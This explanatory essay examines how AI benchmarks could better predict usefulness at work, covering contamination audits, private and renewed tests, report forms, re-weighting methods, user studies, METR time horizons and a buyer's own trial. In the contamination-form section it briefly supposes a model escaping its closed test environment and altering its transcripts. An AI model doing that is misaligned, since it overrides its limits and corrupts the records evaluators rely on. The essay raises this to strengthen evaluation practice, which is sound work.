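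The terms of a contamination audit matter as much as its method. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust that public transparency does, and METR's redacted assessment supports this. But METR was studying how Anthropic does its research, where almost any detail might help a competitor. In a contamination audit, the auditor would need to publish only a few numbers per benchmark. The developer could agree in advance to let the auditor publish those numbers, whatever they are, and keep the right to redact everything else.

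## Which kinds of testing would predict usefulness better?

A confidential audit could show how much of a test a model had seen, but not whether the test predicts anything a buyer cares about. Proposals for better testing range from filling in a form to observing people at work for months. Readers can judge each proposal by the fault it would fix, the evidence for it, its cost and the new problems it would cause.

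### Private and renewed tests

Keeping the questions private, the usual remedy for contamination, prevents only direct contamination, one of the five types that Angulo and colleagues describe. Anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so after the first run, privacy depends on what the developer does with its logs.

Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking it. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games than on its public ones, but most readers can't see both sets, so they can't tell whether the semi-private games are harder or the public ones are too familiar to the model. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make a test harder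 for others to scrutinise.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes a compromise for benchmarks that regulators rely on. Current questions could stay secret, but the public would learn where they came from, how difficult they are, who wrote the hardest ones and how those people were paid, whether they had been tested for contamination, and when the benchmark last changed. The public could then tell if a test was out of date or carelessly built, but not if its answer key was wrong.

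Regularly replacing private questions can make a benchmark easier to audit. Suppose a benchmark has 400 private questions, and every three months its maker replaces 100 and publishes the old ones. If auditors find that 10 of the published 100 are faulty, they can estimate that about 10% of the live questions are faulty too, give or take 6 points, as long as the maker wrote them all in the same way. The audit comes too late for scores already published, but readers can use it to judge how much to trust the next ones.

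Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions takes a lot of work. At the three hours per task that reviewers spent on Terminal-Bench 2, checking 100 new questions every three months would take 300 hours each time, on top of the time needed to write them. Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a quarter of the questions are replaced with ones that are 8 points harder, a model's score drops by 2 points although the model hasn't changed. The benchmark's maker can correct for this by running older models on the new questions, but only while developers still offer those models.

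Angulo and colleagues suggest publishing the procedure that generates the questions, so that anyone can produce a fresh set. This would work for arithmetic problems, where a program can change the names and numbers, but much less well for insurance disputes. It would also give developers unlimited practice questions, which could increase the advantage from practising the test's format.

### A record for every score

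Another proposal is to attach a standard record to each published score. The Contamination Transparency Card sorts overlap between training data and test into four tiers by the form it takes. Evaluation Cards, a reporting standard from 2026, describe the score more generally, including how it breaks down by group. According to a comparison by Angulo and colleagues, neither format covers answers that a model finds during the test. Evaluation Cards have one line on contamination, which the tester fills in before the run.

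Their own form has an entry for each type of contamination. This is a shortened version of their example, for an agent that looks for the genes behind rare diseases.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | Four groups of patients, each with its size and margin of error |
| How the model was run | Exact version of the harness, one attempt, no retrieval |
| Direct contamination | Controlled: answers not published with the scored questions, canary string added |
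| Derivative | Not controlled: questions come from public case reports |
| Temporal | Unknown: nobody can verify the models' training cutoffs |
| Distributional | Not controlled: the tester compares scores with a harder variant instead |
| Acquired during the test | Controlled: network off, transcripts reviewed, no monitoring for escapes |
| Renewal | No question generator published |

A hospital could learn from the fourth line that the agent may be remembering published cases, so the score is a weaker guide to how the agent would do with new patients. The entry for acquired contamination breaks the form's rules. A model that escaped its closed environment could also have altered the transcripts, so without separate monitoring the correct entry is "unknown". A program that checks these forms flags the mistake.

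Testers who enter "unknown" should say whether nobody could know, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. Anthropic's ArXivMath score for Fable 5.1 would get "nobody checked" for derivative contamination.

Filling in a form like this takes a developer very little effort, but there is no evidence yet that it helps readers make better predictions, or even that testers can fill it in reliably. Angulo and colleagues found that the 38 documents they could use fully reported 11% of the form's entries and omitted 60%. The form also relies on testers to be honest, and a neatly completed one could give a buyer false confidence in a test unrelated to the buyer's work.

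### Comparing a new benchmark with the old ones

Benchmark makers rarely check whether a new test adds anything to the existing ones. Zhu turned the methods from his leaderboard study into a protocol for checking this. It needs only the models' release dates and their scores on the new and old benchmarks.

The new benchmark's maker first adjusts every score for the model's release date and checks whether the benchmark measures something distinct from the general factor. The maker then checks whether several factors drawn from the old benchmarks predict the new benchmark's scores better than the old benchmarks' plain average does.

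| Separates from the general factor | Several factors predict it better | Zhu's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It measures an additional ability |
| No | Yes | It shares something with other benchmarks that the average misses |
| No | No | It measures general progress again |

The protocol takes few resources to run, and its code is public. It would help leaderboards avoid presenting the same general trend under many different names. The evidence for it comes from one leaderboard. The four economic benchmarks there were in the middle row, and the prediction result depended on the forecasting method.

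The last row needs careful interpretation. A benchmark that gave random scores would fail the prediction test, because nothing could predict those scores, but so would an excellent test of a useful ability that no existing benchmark covers. Zhu recognises the second problem and says such a benchmark needs to be checked against something outside the leaderboard.

Neither of Zhu's tests provides that outside check, which is what buyers need most. A benchmark could pass both and still be unrelated to performance at work. To find out, somebody has to measure enough of the same models on real work. Merali's experiments each compared 13 models, which is a lot for a study with paid professionals. If a benchmark's scores correlated at 0.7 with the results of 13 models, the 95% interval would still run from about 0.24 to 0.90. Of any two models, the one with the higher score would then be better at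 the job somewhere between 58% and 86% of the time.

### Re-weighting questions to match preferences

Researchers can change how much each question in an existing benchmark counts instead of writing a new benchmark. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* describes a method that adjusts the weight of each question until the benchmark ranks models in the order people prefer them.

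Suppose a benchmark has three questions. Model A gets the first two right, model B gets only the third right, and people prefer B. With equal weights, A leads by 2 to 1. For each pair, the method computes a penalty,

penalty = ln(1 + e^(−(score of preferred model − score of other model)))

which is 1.31 here. If the first two questions count half and the third counts double, B leads by 2 to 1 and the penalty falls to 0.31. The method looks for the weights that make the total penalty over all pairs as small as possible.

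The researchers used results from more than 4,000 open models on about 21,000 questions. They tested the new weights on models they had not used to set those weights. The results below are for models with at least 70 billion parameters. Each figure is the share of pairs in the preferred order, and the target is the ranking the weights were meant to reproduce.

| Target | Equal weights | Best single task | New weights |
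|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first judge | 54% | 68% | 78% |
| Helpfulness, second judge | 48% | 62% | 62% |
| Honesty, first judge | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| Honesty, second judge | 57% | 68% | 75% |

The improvement is large, since the benchmarks did barely better than chance when weighted equally. But much of it came from picking whichever of 52 tasks agreed best with the target, and for one of the judges the new weights added no further improvement.

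Setting the weights took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Twenty well-chosen models were enough, but choosing them required information that nobody would have in advance. A firm that has tried three models at work can't use this method.

The judges were all reward models, not people using the AI systems. Reward models are programs trained to predict which answer somebody would prefer, and these rated answers to a standard set of test prompts. For honesty, the training preferences came from GPT-4. The 54% in the first row could therefore mean that ordinary benchmarks are bad at predicting what people find helpful, or that the reward model is.

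Even real preferences are only sometimes a fair measure of usefulness. They work well when the person choosing can see everything that matters, as with the tone of a speech or the look of a logo, but badly when important faults are hidden. A reader may prefer a fluent legal memo without noticing that it cites a case that doesn't exist, and voters on Chatbot Arena liked the chatty version of Llama 4 far more than the one people could download. Preferences also only rank models and don't measure how often they succeed or how much time they save. And if developers knew which questions carried the most weight, they could train for those.

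The method needs only a ranking, so an industry group with data on many models could use one based on correction time or cost instead of preferences.

### Measuring what happens to users

Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure the user instead of the model's answers. They define utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal as a result of using the AI system:

utility = ability after − ability before

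"Ability" here is a list of separate measures, such as the quality of decisions and how much a person remembers. Evaluators also have to choose what to compare with. Suppose a junior programmer fixes 10 bugs a week before she gets an AI assistant. Six months later she fixes 14 with it and 9 without it. The assistant now helps her fix 5 more bugs a week (14 − 9), but she fixes 1 fewer on her own than she used to (9 − 10). If her unaided rate had fallen to 7, the assistant would appear to help her fix 7 more, even though she was still fixing only 14 in total. An evaluator who reported only the difference between her work with and without the tool would be counting her lost skill as a benefit.

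Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The seller reports that the assistant passes 89% of its tests and that engineers finish tickets 32% faster. Mondal and Bhardwaj would first list who is affected, including junior engineers, security engineers and the software's users, and what each group wants. The company would then choose measures for each group, work out how the assistant might change them, and track the results over time. It might find that senior engineers save time while security engineers get more flaws to repair, a difference that an average would hide.

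Mondal and Bhardwaj support their argument with 28 cases in which systems did well on standard measures but badly in use. The cases illustrate how this happens, but they can't show how common it is because they include only failures. Several also involve older prediction software rather than generative AI, such as a hospital model that missed 67% of sepsis cases.

Studies like these are slow. A six-month study of Claude Fable 5 that began in June 2026 would have ended after Anthropic released two successors. Such studies also need a control group, preferably a randomised one, because junior programmers improve in six months anyway. To save money, Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users as one of their tools. Because the simulated patients in the Oxford trial behaved so differently from real people, researchers would have to check the simulations against real users first.

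Angela Aristidou, who studies how organisations use AI, proposes testing AI within teams over time. Tests of individuals can miss effects on the whole team. In a hypothetical law firm, three clerks each need an hour to draft a contract and one lawyer needs 20 minutes to review it, so the team finishes 24 contracts in an eight-hour day. With AI, the clerks need only half an hour per draft, but the drafts contain subtler mistakes and the lawyer now needs 35 minutes to review each one. The team's output would fall to about 14 contracts a day, even though a test of the clerks alone would show that they work twice as fast.

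Over time, the firm might hire a second reviewer or the lawyer might learn which mistakes to look for, so a one-week test could underestimate how useful the system is. When researchers test whole teams, each team counts as only one observation, however many people are in it. They would need dozens of teams to separate the AI system's effect from ordinary differences between teams, and few employers have that many doing the same work.

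### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Tasks that take a person days are closer to the work employers want to hand over than questions that take minutes. METR has gone further than most in testing longer tasks. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons are getting harder to measure as models improve.

One problem is the shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, but only to 31. If a model completes half of those, the standard error of its success rate is 9 percentage points. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the figures for how long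 people take are more often guesses when the tasks are long.

Those guesses affect the length of time horizons more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed their doubling time by less than 10%. Equal multiples of a horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

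Better measurements are expensive. Paying three experts $100 an hour to each complete thirty 40-hour tasks would cost $360,000. The tasks could also soon become too easy to measure the limits of new models. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow from 10 hours when the experts start to 40 hours eight months later.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results. The update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar",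 compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such tasks are closer to real research, but they need expert judges, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the work it already gives to AI. OpenAI did this in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so these rates don't apply to all of their work.

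*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured for the same models. A ratio like this is very sensitive to requests that no model could complete, so it does not prove that benchmarks are useless for predicting real work.

Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on 10-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 2-hour tasks, with the odds changing at a steady rate as tasks get longer. If 15% of the requests at work are impossible because an important file is missing, the model has to complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. Its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) then falls from 2 hours to about 24 minutes. If 19% are impossible, its 80% horizon falls to under 4 minutes, about 32 times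 shorter than the original 2 hours, while its 50% horizon falls only from 10 hours to a little under 6. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that benchmark horizons are a bad guide to reliability at work, where impossible and unclear requests are common, but weak evidence that the models are 33 times less capable than the benchmarks indicate.

### Fifty tasks of the buyer's own

A buyer can run a small version of OpenAI's study before choosing a model. Suppose an insurer wants help writing letters that explain its decisions on claims. It picks 50 past claims at random, including the messy ones, and has two models draft a letter for each, using the software its staff would use. Two employees correct the drafts until they are fit to send and record how long each one takes. Each employee corrects half of each model's drafts and never sees the same claim twice. A senior colleague, who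 doesn't know where any letter came from, then checks the corrected letters and the ones staff originally sent for serious errors. The insurer values working time at $60 an hour and estimates that a serious error costs it $400.

| | Staff alone | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time per letter | 40 minutes | 18 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Cost of that time | $40 | $18 | $12 |
| Model fee | – | $1 | $1 |
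| Serious errors in 50 letters | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cost of errors per letter | $8 | $16 | $40 |
| Total per letter | $48 | $35 | $53 |

Model A saves $13 per letter. Model B saves the most time but costs more than using no AI, because its mistakes are harder to spot. The senior colleague also compared the two models' uncorrected drafts and preferred B's for 34 of the 50 claims because they read better, so anyone relying on a preference test would have chosen the wrong model.

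This test estimates rank, level and gain on the buyer's own work, which a public benchmark does not. If the claims have never been public, contamination is unlikely. The test would take about 50 hours of staff time, or $3,000, which the insurer would recover after about 230 letters if A's advantage is real.

The test's weak point is that it measures error rates imprecisely. If the difference in correction time between the two models typically varies by about 15 minutes from claim to claim, B's 6-minute advantage is nearly three times its standard error. But the difference between five errors and two is only 1.2 standard errors. B saves $6 of working time per letter compared with A, so it would be the better choice unless its error rate was at least 1.5 percentage points higher. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 1,500 letters per model. Even A's advantage over staff alone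 isn't certain, because it would disappear if A's true error rate were about 5 points higher than theirs, and the test found a difference of 2 points with a standard error of 3.4.

The insurer could keep counting errors after it starts using A, or it could add a final check to catch some of them. If a five-minute check caught half of the serious errors, each letter would cost $32 with A, $38 with B and $49 with staff alone, so both models would be worth using even if neither improved.

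The insurer would have to repeat this test for each new model, but it can reuse its 50 claims as long as they stay private. The test also covers only letters that staff already write, so it would miss any new work that AI makes worthwhile. And because the employees knew they were being timed, they may have corrected the drafts more carefully than usual. An insurer with enough staff could also randomly assign people to the two models and have them do the whole job, as METR did in its pilot with two Claude models. That would include the time people spend explaining the claim to the model, which a test of finished drafts leaves out.
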